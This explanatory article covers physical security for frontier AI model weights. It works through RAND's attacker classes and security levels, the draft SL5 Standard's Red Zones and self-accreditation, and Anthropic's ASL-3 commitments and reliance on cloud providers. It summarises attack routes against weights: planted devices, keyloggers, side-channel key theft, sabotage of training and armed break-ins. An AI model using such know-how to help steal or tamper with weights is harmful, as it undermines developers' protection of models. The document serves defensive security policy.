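# Physical security for frontier model weights: what protection frameworks require and what hyperscale data centers document

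## Why physical access to a data center matters for model weights

Physical security for model weights concerns who can reach the machines that store and run an AI model. It includes fences, guards, locked halls, vetting of staff and contractors, and shielding against signals that leak from equipment. Its methods come partly from commercial data centers and partly from the way governments guard secrets. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research nonprofit RAND that lists 38 ways to steal an advanced model and proposes five levels of protection.

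Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Before training, a developer fixes the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output. Training then repeatedly adjusts the numbers in those calculations, using huge amounts of data, until the outputs are useful. Training is the expensive part, and RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

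Someone who copies the trained weights skips all of that. According to RAND, a thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND priced that computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An engineer can memorize the architecture, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. The developer also loses control of the model once the weights are stolen. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever holds stolen weights can remove the safety training and use the model for any purpose. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

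Frontier models, the most advanced of their day, take up terabytes of storage. Their size helps defenders on a monitored network because, as RAND notes, a transfer that large is easier to notice or block. It helps much less against a person in the server hall, because a single commercial drive holds several terabytes and fits in a bag.

### Where the copies sit

RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, serving the public through an online interface, and installation at another organization, which then runs the model. Each tends to produce copies of the weights. A training run saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, and some stay on disk after the run ends. Researchers make copies to experiment on. Serving the public means loading the weights into the memory of many machines at once, often in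 several buildings.

Not all of these copies are in data centers. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to scale this back. RAND treats stray copies as a route of attack, since a forgotten backup contains the same model as the guarded original. In the press release for its study, RAND (2024) listed centralizing all copies on a limited number of monitored systems among its most urgent recommendations. Keeping the weights in fewer places makes the physical security of each one more important.

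### Why encryption is not enough

Encryption protects stored weights against the simplest physical theft, in which someone removes a drive from a rack. The thief can't read the data as long as the keys are safe elsewhere.

RAND concludes that encryption alone "is not sufficient to prevent an attacker with physical access" from getting at the data, even if the attacker takes nothing during the intrusion. A machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a legitimate user or program must eventually supply a password or key. An attacker who has a few minutes alone with the machine can install a keylogger, which records what a user types, or software that copies data once somebody has opened it. After the next legitimate login, the attacker can receive the secret over a radio link or come back to collect it.

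The tools for a physical attack can be cheap. RAND lists an $80 USB drive that injects keystrokes and a $180 cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer. It also describes how thieves disguised as night cleaners installed keyloggers on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank's London offices, hoping to steal at least £100 million. Intruders run a greater risk of arrest than hackers, but RAND notes that if a building is easy to enter, a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals and take almost no risk itself.

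These examples come from ordinary PCs and offices. Nobody types passwords at a rack of AI servers, and an operator can disable the ports these devices use, so an attack there needs different equipment. But the server still receives a key at some point, and hardware that an attacker altered beforehand may be able to observe it. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted in memory and let a remote party check what code is running, reduces this risk. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored it in 2024 but thought it wasn't yet ready for production.

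Data centers also sometimes rely on physical security instead of encryption. Google states that it encrypts communication between workloads on its cloud infrastructure, exempting only high-performance workloads whose traffic stays inside a data center's physical security layers. It does not say whether these include AI training. Where an exemption applies, someone who taps a cable inside the building could read the traffic without having to break any encryption.

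### Four aims of an intruder

To steal the weights, the aim RAND studied, an attacker must move terabytes of data out of the site. Limits on how fast data can leave the network make this harder, as do searches of people and equipment at the exit.

A cap on outgoing data does little to prevent theft of the keys that unlock the weights, because an encryption key is commonly only 32 bytes long. Many experts consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel (an unintended signal such as power use or radio emission), but RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 worth of equipment. Shielding and tamper-resistant key storage are therefore important. A thief who has a key still needs an encrypted copy of the weights, or a login that the key will open, so key theft is usually one step in a longer operation.

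An intruder may instead want to tamper with the model or the machines that train it. Nothing has to leave the building in that case, so exit searches won't detect it. The defender has to control who can change hardware and code, and regularly check that neither has been tampered with. Thiergart warns of covert sabotage that at first has only a gradual effect, so that a developer wastes time and computing power on a model that underperforms for no visible reason.

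An attacker may be able to destroy capacity without entering a server hall, since transformers, generators and cooling equipment often stand outside it. TIME's *Exclusive Report* covers a study in which Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, claims that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Gladstone redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check the figure. The outage could last that long because many critical components come mostly or only from China and are on back order for several years. Distance, barriers around the power equipment and a stock of spare parts help against this kind of attack but do little to stop a technician from stealing weights on a hidden drive.

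RAND's study does not cover the integrity or availability of models, so its security levels apply to the two kinds of theft and only indirectly to tampering or destruction.

### The kinds of site

Weights can sit in four kinds of building, which differ in who controls the gate and who else is inside.

The first is a building owned by a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs very large data centers and rents out computing. Google writes that it designs and builds its own data centers and protects them with biometric identification, metal detection, cameras, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection. One company decides who enters a building that holds many customers' data. Google's cloud is multi-tenant, meaning that customers share buildings, networks and often machines. Google spreads their data over tens of thousands of similar machines unless a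 customer arranges for dedicated ones.

A hyperscaler may also lease a hall in another company's data center. The landlord then runs the outer gate and often the power and cooling, while the tenant guards its own space. Google says it operates its own biometric systems, cameras and metal detectors at such sites, independent of the landlord's security.

In a colocation building, several companies rent racks and share electricity, cooling and network connections. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, a press article, argues that a neighboring tenant or short-term maintenance contractor could plant a device or swap a component there without an elaborate hack. According to the article, colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, so the typical colocation building is much smaller than the sites where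 developers train frontier models.

The newest kind of data center is a campus for a single AI developer, such as OpenAI's Stargate project. Such a campus has no risk from neighboring tenants, but it puts much of that developer's capacity in a known place, and thousands of builders and suppliers pass through before any model is installed. Edouard Harris of Gladstone told TIME that companies could end up with dozens of sites that nobody can retrofit to the necessary level of security. He has a professional interest in the subject, but his worry about timing is sound, because an owner can add cameras to a finished building far more easily than shielding or thicker walls.

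### Attackers and security levels

The protection a site needs depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity (OC) and defines a matching security level (SL) for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reprints both sets of definitions unchanged.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical operations | Matching level |
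|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
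| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

OC4 and OC5 are RAND's classes for state-level attackers. Both include specialists in physical operations and human intelligence, along with state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The budgets exclude a state's existing infrastructure, so they understate the resources available to an operation. The classes describe operations rather than countries, and a top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, with OC5 reserved for the handful it cares about most.

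RAND is less confident about the protection that higher security levels provide. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading institutions, but only that one could plausibly claim an SL5 system thwarts most top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the Security Level 5 Task Force, keeps the word "plausibly" in its own definition. It also covers tampering and loss of availability, which RAND set aside.

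RAND's experts estimated how likely a single operation of each class is to succeed with each method of attack. For physical methods, the feasibility table in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives these ranges:

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive machines | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Planting portable devices | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Reaching devices in other places, such as homes | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
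| Defeating locks, cameras and alarms | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

The experts had in mind an average technology company with only SL1 defenses, plus whatever specific defense the method has to overcome, so their estimates are not the odds against a guarded AI campus. They counted an attack as successful if it achieved a useful step toward the weights, which may fall well short of obtaining them. Their opinions on physical attacks also varied widely. The differences between attackers are still informative. Planting a device is about as feasible for a criminal group or an insider (OC3) as for a top-priority state operation (OC5), while defeating the access control system goes from unlikely at OC3 to very likely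 at OC5. A site that relies on electronic locks and cameras may therefore be well protected against criminals but poorly protected against OC5 attackers.

RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. This matters for sites abroad, because RAND warns that weights will be much harder to secure in countries whose own intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

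### What public documents can prove

RAND's lists of measures are benchmarks, expert estimates of the minimum needed to meet each level's goal. They are based on interviews with 32 people, including six government specialists in information security. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and a site that lacks a listed measure may reach the same goal in another way.

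AI developers publish commitments about what they will do, and outsiders can point to a later breach. Determining whether a developer has carried out a commitment in a particular building takes an audit or an inspection.

Cloud companies publish descriptions of their security controls for customers and their auditors. Google dates its infrastructure overview to June 2024 and warns that its policies and systems may have changed since. These descriptions are reasonable evidence that a company uses a control somewhere, but weak evidence of how well the control works or whether every site has it.

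Omissions from a company's public description of its security prove very little. Google's description of its premises mentions biometric readers and laser sensors but doesn't give the number of guards or a response time, and a company with excellent guards would have good reason to publish neither. At SL4, RAND also requires an organization to treat the details of its weight security system as sensitive. A hyperscaler that met SL4 might therefore publish no more about its defenses than one that fell well short.

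## How the physical requirements rise from SL1 to SL5

RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a developer aiming for SL4 must also implement every measure listed for SL1 to SL3. Each row of the table below shows only the measures that level adds. Most of these measures apply to the building that holds the weights, and a few apply to offices, staff and testing.

| Level | New measures at the data center | New measures for offices, staff and testing |
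|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Most copies of the weights sit in the data centers of standard cloud providers, which have guards | None |
| SL2 | Guards, entry for authorized people only, limits on visitors and a log of their visits | Cameras, alarms and guards at offices; the developer's own ID readers on secure areas; shredding of printed papers |
| SL3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines; frequent sweeps for intruders (for example hourly) and routine sweeps for unauthorized devices (for example monthly) | Specialists who test the defenses by trying to get in |
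| SL4 | Guards and electronic systems on every route; a paper and an electronic record of every entry; no phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the protected setup | A ban on unauthorized devices near the work network, with no exceptions for guests; testers with experience of foreign intelligence services |
| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; supervised access for everyone; frequent inspection of every device (for example weekly); protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people with sensitive access |

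At the first two levels, a developer that rents from a large cloud company needs to make almost no new arrangements for guards. RAND states that storing weights with a standard cloud provider satisfies the SL2 requirement for guarded buildings and authorized entry. The main change at SL2 is that weights may be stored only on servers, never on laptops. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for this level, although it counts them among the biggest risks to an SL2 system. Badge checks do little to stop a dishonest employee who is authorized to enter.

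SL3 adds insiders to the threat model and introduces requirements for the floor plan. Every route from a public space to the machines must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, at all hours. The developer must run this security itself or hire a high-end security firm. RAND doesn't accept security run by the building's owner, so a developer in a leased hall or a colocation building can't rely on the landlord's guards.

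The SL3 sweeps are meant to find people or devices that have already got past the doors. A monthly search limits how long a planted device can keep working, though it won't stop an attack that takes a few minutes. The search takes a lot of labor because RAND calls for it to be meticulous, and a large hall has thousands of servers and cables in which to hide a device.

At SL4, no one person or pair of people may be able to reach the protected setup without further approval. Third parties may never enter it, which is a serious constraint in a business that relies on outside technicians for repairs. RAND lets the developer define the protected setup as anything from a single device to a whole data center. If it is the whole data center, the ban on digital devices extends to every technician's phone and laptop, and the operator needs diagnostic tools that never leave the site.

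RAND's SL5 list adds a rule that nobody may work on the system alone, even with full authorization. It also calls for inspections for drill holes, surveillance devices and replaced cables. In the isolated network that RAND describes for training and much of the research, staff physically remove or disable cameras, antennas, USB ports and similar parts, because an attacker could turn them back on if they were only disabled in software.

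### What Top Secret/SCI protection means

Top Secret is the highest general level of US classification. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that needs further restrictions, often because it could reveal a source or method. Government staff handle it in an SCI facility (SCIF), a room or building the US government has approved for the purpose. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705 and its technical standards specify how to build and guard a SCIF.

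At SL5, RAND calls for protection equivalent to a SCIF's for any system that contains the weights or has access to them. It refers developers to the public construction specifications for SCIFs and advises them to consult government bodies for the full requirements. The site doesn't need government accreditation.

The construction of the building changes most at SL5. At SL4, RAND calls for some protection against eavesdropping, such as keeping the machines away from windows and thin shared walls, but explicitly doesn't require a SCIF-like solution. An owner can probably meet much of the SL3 and SL4 requirements in an existing building by adding doors, guards and procedures.

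In 2024 RAND thought SL5 as a whole was not yet achievable and expected developers to need help from the national security community. The harder requirements include a new kind of tamper-resistant hardware that could run a model without ever releasing its weights. The guards and supervised rooms are not the main obstacle, since governments already use both.

RAND rarely puts a number on a physical measure, which is a weakness of the lists. The sweep intervals are only examples, and the lists don't specify how many guards a site needs or how fast they must respond to an alarm. As a result, two honest assessors could visit the same building and disagree about whether it meets SL4.

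### From attack methods to levels

RAND derived the lists largely from its catalog of 38 attack methods, which it sorts into nine categories. It included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. Seven of the 38 methods are forms of unauthorized physical access. Several others, such as wiretaps, leaking signals and bribed employees, can also involve someone on site or nearby, but RAND puts them in other categories.

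Experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND assigned each measure to the security level with the same number as the weakest class of attacker that scores above 1 on the method the measure is meant to stop.

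The ranges in the earlier feasibility table translate directly into these scores. The last column below matches measures to methods by their content.

| Method | Scores for OC3, OC4, OC5 | Level under the rule | Measures that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive machines | 3, 3, 4 | SL3 or lower | Guards from SL1, two barriers on every route at SL3 |
| Planting portable devices | 4, 4, 4 | SL3 or lower | Staff training at SL2, device sweeps at SL3 |
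| Reaching devices in other places | 3, 4, 5 | SL3 or lower | No weights on laptops and encrypted disks at SL2 |
| Defeating locks, cameras and alarms | 1, 3, 5 | SL4 | Human guards alongside electronic systems at SL4 |
| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 1, 2, 3 | SL4 | Confidential computing that resists physical attack at SL4, tamperproof enclosures at SL5 |
| Armed break-in | 1, 2, 4 | SL4 | Armed guards at SL5 |
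| Military takeover | 1, 1, 2 | SL5 | None that would clearly stop it |

The rule explains much of the pattern. Criminals are unlikely to defeat a good electronic access system, so RAND first requires human guards as well as electronics on every route at SL4. The rule explains armed break-ins less well. They score 2 for OC4, which would justify a specific defense at SL4, but RAND first mentions armed guards at SL5. This needn't be a mistake, because RAND used the scores as a starting point and then revised the lists over several rounds of consultation.

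A company could not hire a guard force able to hold off an army, so the useful defenses against a military takeover are probably in the hardware. If a machine destroys its keys when someone opens it, the soldiers capture only encrypted data. At SL5, RAND forbids any backup system for recovering lost keys.

The scores also show why the physical requirements climb so steeply at the highest security levels. RAND counts eight attack methods that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for state-level attackers at OC4 or OC5. Half of these are physical, compared with less than a fifth of the catalog. The four physical methods are defeating access controls, breaking into protected hardware, armed break-ins and military takeovers.

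RAND's scores are for a single operation, so a cutoff at 20 percent can understate the risk from repeated attempts. A method that works 15 percent of the time scores 1, but five independent attempts have about a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This is a larger problem for hacking than for break-ins, because a failed burglary tends to end in arrests and put the guards on alert.

The evidence behind the physical scores is also thin. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. The published scores are a rough center of opinion, not a formal average. RAND's 32 interviewees included information security specialists, AI company staff, independent AI experts and two insider threat specialists, but RAND lists no group of physical security specialists. Some interviewees may well have physical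 security experience, but the scores for armed break-ins still deserve less confidence than those for stolen passwords.

### What the experts disagreed about

RAND found much less agreement among experts about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. At SL3, the experts disagreed only about details, such as whether to add or remove a few items. For OC4 and OC5, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough, while others doubted that anything would work.

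The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that experts expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Phone bans and constant supervision may be among them. The experts also agreed more on which measures belong on each list than on which ones matter most for security, so a developer that can implement only half of the SL4 list gets little guidance on which half to choose.

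This disagreement makes it hard to plan a building. If the experts who trust SL3 are right, a developer that builds to SCIF rules wastes money and needlessly slows down its researchers. If the pessimists are right, SCIF construction won't stop an OC5 operation, though it could still help against OC4. Neither view justifies skipping the SL3 measures.

RAND generally advises developers to get one security level working well before they spend heavily on the next. It says a developer that has to move up several levels within a few years may need to start early on the higher-level requirements that take longest to meet. At a data center, these are likely to be walls, shielding and layout, so an owner in that position has to commit to them before experts have settled whether they are necessary.

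### Why a building has no level of its own

RAND's security levels apply to a whole system, including software, staff, suppliers and every copy of the weights, so guarding a site well does not make it an "SL3 data center". At SL3, for example, no more than 20 people may be able to copy the weights, and the security team must have at least two dozen members or 5 percent of the organization's headcount, whichever is larger. The owner of a building controls neither of these. RAND also warns that extra spending on one category of defense does not make up for a gap in another. Guards at one site cannot protect a second copy that a researcher has left on a poorly secured server elsewhere.

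The SL1 entry, "Data centers of cloud providers", is the minimum that RAND expects of a developer at that level, not a rating of Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's buildings. A cloud site with two staffed checkpoints and hourly patrols could meet much of the SL3 physical list. RAND suspects that standard cloud service can't meet the SL4 requirements for storing weights, but those requirements concern isolation from other users and networks more than the quality of the guards.

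RAND also requires the system to have two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer must hold even if all the others fail. Doors, cameras and alarms that all depend on one badge database may not be independent layers, because an attacker who controls the database could defeat them together.

One campus can also contain assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rename the 2024 levels "weight security levels" and add a parallel set for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. They suggest that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. When comparing buildings, the most precise claim possible is that a site's physical measures match RAND's list for a given level.

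### The SL5 Standard

RAND deliberately did not write a standard. The Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is developing one for the top level. It has a small core team and a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from AI developers, government security specialists and data center operators. It aims to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of activating it within six months of deciding to.

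Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 as a preliminary draft and expect to refine it significantly. It covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as construction and hardware procurement. Most of it is a control overlay, which adds to or tightens the controls in an existing catalog, here NIST SP 800-53 from the US standards institute. The facility rules have their own chapter because the catalog has no direct equivalent. Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 needs many other controls, so a site could meet everything in version 0.1 and still fall short of SL5.

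The draft is not a fully independent check on RAND's conclusions, because its acknowledgments name three people whom RAND also thanked in 2024: Jason Clinton of Anthropic, and Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, the former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud respectively. The draft states that a mention does not imply endorsement. The technical group's five working groups cover machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. None is devoted to physical security, which may be one reason the draft relies so heavily on existing government rules for buildings.

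The threat model is RAND's OC5 class, with the same 1,000 experts and budget of up to $1 billion. RAND assumed that most models must be available online to the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose model is increasingly valuable for internal work and less so for serving paying customers. A network that serves only internal research doesn't need outside connections, and the draft prohibits them. This makes a sealed facility more practical, but the draft does not solve how to serve the public from inside one.

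### Red Zones and Black Zones

The draft divides a site into zones based on network access to protected information. Any system with that access must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area built to the SCIF construction standards. A Black Zone has no network path to the information. The two can share a building, so an operator could keep offices and isolated equipment outside the hardened area.

Red Zones extend well beyond the server hall. Thiergart and colleagues allow researchers to connect from other places, such as an office in San Francisco, but only if the office meets the same requirements, so every desk with access to the protected network must be in a Red Zone. The Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network whose machines have direct access to the weights, is a smaller part of this system and must be in a single facility.

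A Red Zone is an enclosure whose walls, floor and ceiling form a barrier without gaps. The draft prohibits windows unless a safety code requires them, and any such window must be shielded and impossible to open. Openings for power, ventilation and fire suppression must preserve the barrier. The draft also prohibits wireless devices, so all equipment must use cables. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that makes it hard to follow someone else in. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is inside. The draft also sets shielding requirements and, unlike RAND, gives alarm response times in minutes.

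These rules come from what the draft calls an "applicable subset" of ICD 705. Which parts apply depends on whether the developer is mainly worried about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage, misbehaving AI systems and stolen research ideas. The distinction makes sense because some requirements address only some of these threats. Soundproofing, for instance, protects conversations about research but not weights, which are too large to leak through speech. However, the facilities chapter doesn't specify which requirements belong to which subset, so two developers could build quite different facilities and both claim to follow the draft. The draft suggests that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705, along with extra rules written for AI data centers.

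### A company that approves its own building

RAND doesn't require government accreditation or name anyone to accredit in the government's place. Thiergart and colleagues give that role to the company's chief security officer or a site security manager. They also replace government security clearances with SenL-5, the highest of five sensitivity levels that the company assigns to its staff.

There are practical reasons for this. ICD 705 exists to protect classified intelligence, and a developer without a government contract may have no agency to turn to. Waiting for one could also use up much of the time before 2028. A security officer already has a strong reason to secure the building properly, since the company could lose its most valuable asset in a theft.

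The company has a conflict of interest because it decides which models need SL5 protection, which threats to prioritize, who receives SenL-5 clearance and whether the finished building passes. A security officer who withholds approval may delay the company's most important project. Two people must authorize sensitive operations on the weights, yet a single employee can accredit the building that houses them. RAND observed in 2024 that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own organization. That risk is greatest when the same team also assesses the result.

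At SL4, RAND also calls for the security team to have a veto over changes to products, networks and the work environment, even commercially important ones, and for outside testers to attack the system. Together, these measures would give a security officer real power and regular evidence from outside the company. But testers mostly learn whether they can get past doors, locks and guards. They can't easily see whether a contractor properly installed the shielding behind a finished wall, so somebody has to inspect it during construction. The draft's facilities chapter does not require the inspector to come from outside the company.

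Private accreditors also know less about state attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An agency with access to those cases can judge a building against them, while a company's security officer has only public knowledge and what officials choose to share.

Thiergart and colleagues recognize this kind of problem in staff vetting. One of the three open questions in their introduction is whether private vetting is good enough or the government has to take part. Much the same doubt applies to accreditation, which isn't among the three. Self-accreditation may be workable for getting a facility built by 2028 or 2029, but from that alone a regulator would learn only that the company is satisfied with its own building.

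## What AI developers commit to in their own published standards

RAND's lists and the SL5 Standard are not binding. Developers make their public commitments in their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will protect models that have them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published more on weight security than most of its rivals, so its documents show most clearly what such a commitment covers.

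Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, on if-then rules: if a model exceeded a certain capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), which are separate from RAND's security levels. ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 applies to more dangerous models, such as those that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

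### The attackers ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's May 2025 report on putting ASL-3 into effect reprints the security standard from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which aims for models that are "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". "Most attackers" covers hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programs that attack broadly without targeting Anthropic specifically. The standard excludes state programs that do target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated" insiders.

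Anthropic has given two different reasons for these exclusions. In 2025 it expected further testing to confirm that its model would not meaningfully increase the harm such attackers could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, instead states that stopping nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders requires security investments beyond what the company has achieved. Only the 2025 reason, if it holds, implies that the gap does little damage. A security blogger's account of the next Risk Report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic believes no frontier developer currently has that level of security.

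ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters most for a server hall. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition has no skill requirement, so a technician who replaces drives in a rack that runs Claude would seem to qualify, even with no hacking ability. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders with real access, so ASL-3 is a weaker commitment on this point.

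Anthropic widened the exclusion on May 14, 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

### Mostly offices, rarely server halls

Anthropic's most specific plans for physical security are from October 2024, when it described the safeguards it intended for ASL-3. It planned to use specialist equipment to search regularly for surveillance devices, to sweep regularly for intruders, and to run tests in which a team tries to break in. These measures closely resemble what RAND asks for at SL3. But Anthropic called the plans non-binding and referred only to "physical spaces" and "physical premises", which could mean offices, data centers or both.

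In its May 2025 report, Anthropic discusses physical security mainly in terms of offices. It lists layered office security, monitoring, guest management and secure destruction of storage media. Its examples of physical attacks are someone breaking into an office to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, or coercing an employee to help, and they do not include a break-in at a data center. The report summarizes only part of a program with more than 100 new controls, so the sweeps planned in 2024 may well take place.

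Physical attacks are also one of six categories in the February 2026 threat model, but none of the ten controls that Anthropic lists as notable guards a building. Several of them limit what someone can do over a network:

- The company caps how fast data can leave sensitive environments.
- A second employee has to approve access to the weights.
- Technical controls block anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the security perimeter.
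- Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, even if the attacker has valid credentials.

None of these measures would stop someone from pulling a drive out of a rack. Protection against that depends on encryption and the data hall's guards, and another company often owns the hall.

The August list contains the same kinds of controls. Ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but redacted the caveats and didn't identify which controls they apply to.

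### How a promise passes to the landlord

In February 2026 Anthropic offered its main commercial models directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its security commitment must therefore cover data centers where it employs neither the guards nor the technicians, and Anthropic relies mainly on contracts to do this.

The 2025 report requires outside partners to have equivalent security controls. Anthropic names nine such controls, including multi-factor authentication, audit logs, penetration testing and protection against insider threats. It also asks for logical separation, meaning that software rather than a wall or cage keeps customers apart. The list does not include guards, locks or cameras. The requirement for equivalent controls might still cover them, but that depends on contracts that outsiders can't read.

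A customer usually checks a cloud provider through audit reports. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. The cloud provider commissions one audit and shares the report with its customers under a confidentiality agreement. When a customer commissions its own SOC 2 audit, the auditor can exclude the provider's controls and refer to the provider's report instead. Anthropic has a SOC 2 Type 2 attestation and several other certifications, but these don't by themselves show that anyone working for Anthropic has inspected the data center halls where Claude runs.

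These audits help catch neglect, such as a badge that still works after an employee has left, but they aren't designed to assess whether a foreign intelligence service could get a technician hired. The provider also writes the description that the auditor tests, and writes it with thousands of ordinary customers in mind.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this leaves Anthropic unable to keep its promise. He infers from the many cloud regions offering Claude that the weights sit in many ordinary Google, Amazon and Microsoft data centers. He thinks it quite unlikely that Anthropic can watch the cameras there or see tamper-proof records of who physically reached the machines. Even with such records, he says, Anthropic could do little to confirm how the machines are wired. His inferences are reasonable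 given the public information, but he has not seen the contracts.

A commenter replied to Habryka on Anthropic's behalf that ASL-3 protections extend to every deployment environment, including cloud platforms, and that the company had made no exceptions, but could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether a cloud provider would be unable to extract the weights even if its senior executives backed the attempt.

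Both sides could be right. Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment does not cover sophisticated insiders. If a provider's executives and technicians count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic would be keeping its commitment even though the weights would be exposed to people at three other companies.

The problem may grow as Anthropic adds suppliers. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists several reasons that weights are becoming harder to protect, including new computing capacity at providers whose security maturity varies. Vendors have already exposed other assets. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them use unreleased Claude models for about two weeks. They did not reach any weights, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

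### Anthropic's plans for its own data centers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, a division introduced in Version 3.0 in February 2026. For the industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3.

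At the research threshold, the industry recommendation extends to teams backed by top-tier states and to malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. ASL-3 excludes many of these attackers. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused to build stronger protection while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. It therefore won't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, although it has made some commitments that apply if competitors do the same. This is a stronger reason not to pause alone than not to add guards or locked doors, which a developer can do without waiting for anyone.

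Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) gives more concrete plans, which the policy describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal was a small prototype of the company's main workflows under extreme security. Anthropic's archived *Previous goals* (2026) says the prototype was meant to simulate isolated networks, limited remote connections and "commensurate physical security controls", and to show how much these measures would slow down work.

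On October 19, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of this goal but had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work". It had spent most of its effort measuring how much isolated computing environments reduce productivity. That was a sensible place to start, since a software company can test a network much faster than a building. Physical controls can also slow people down, but how much is still unknown.

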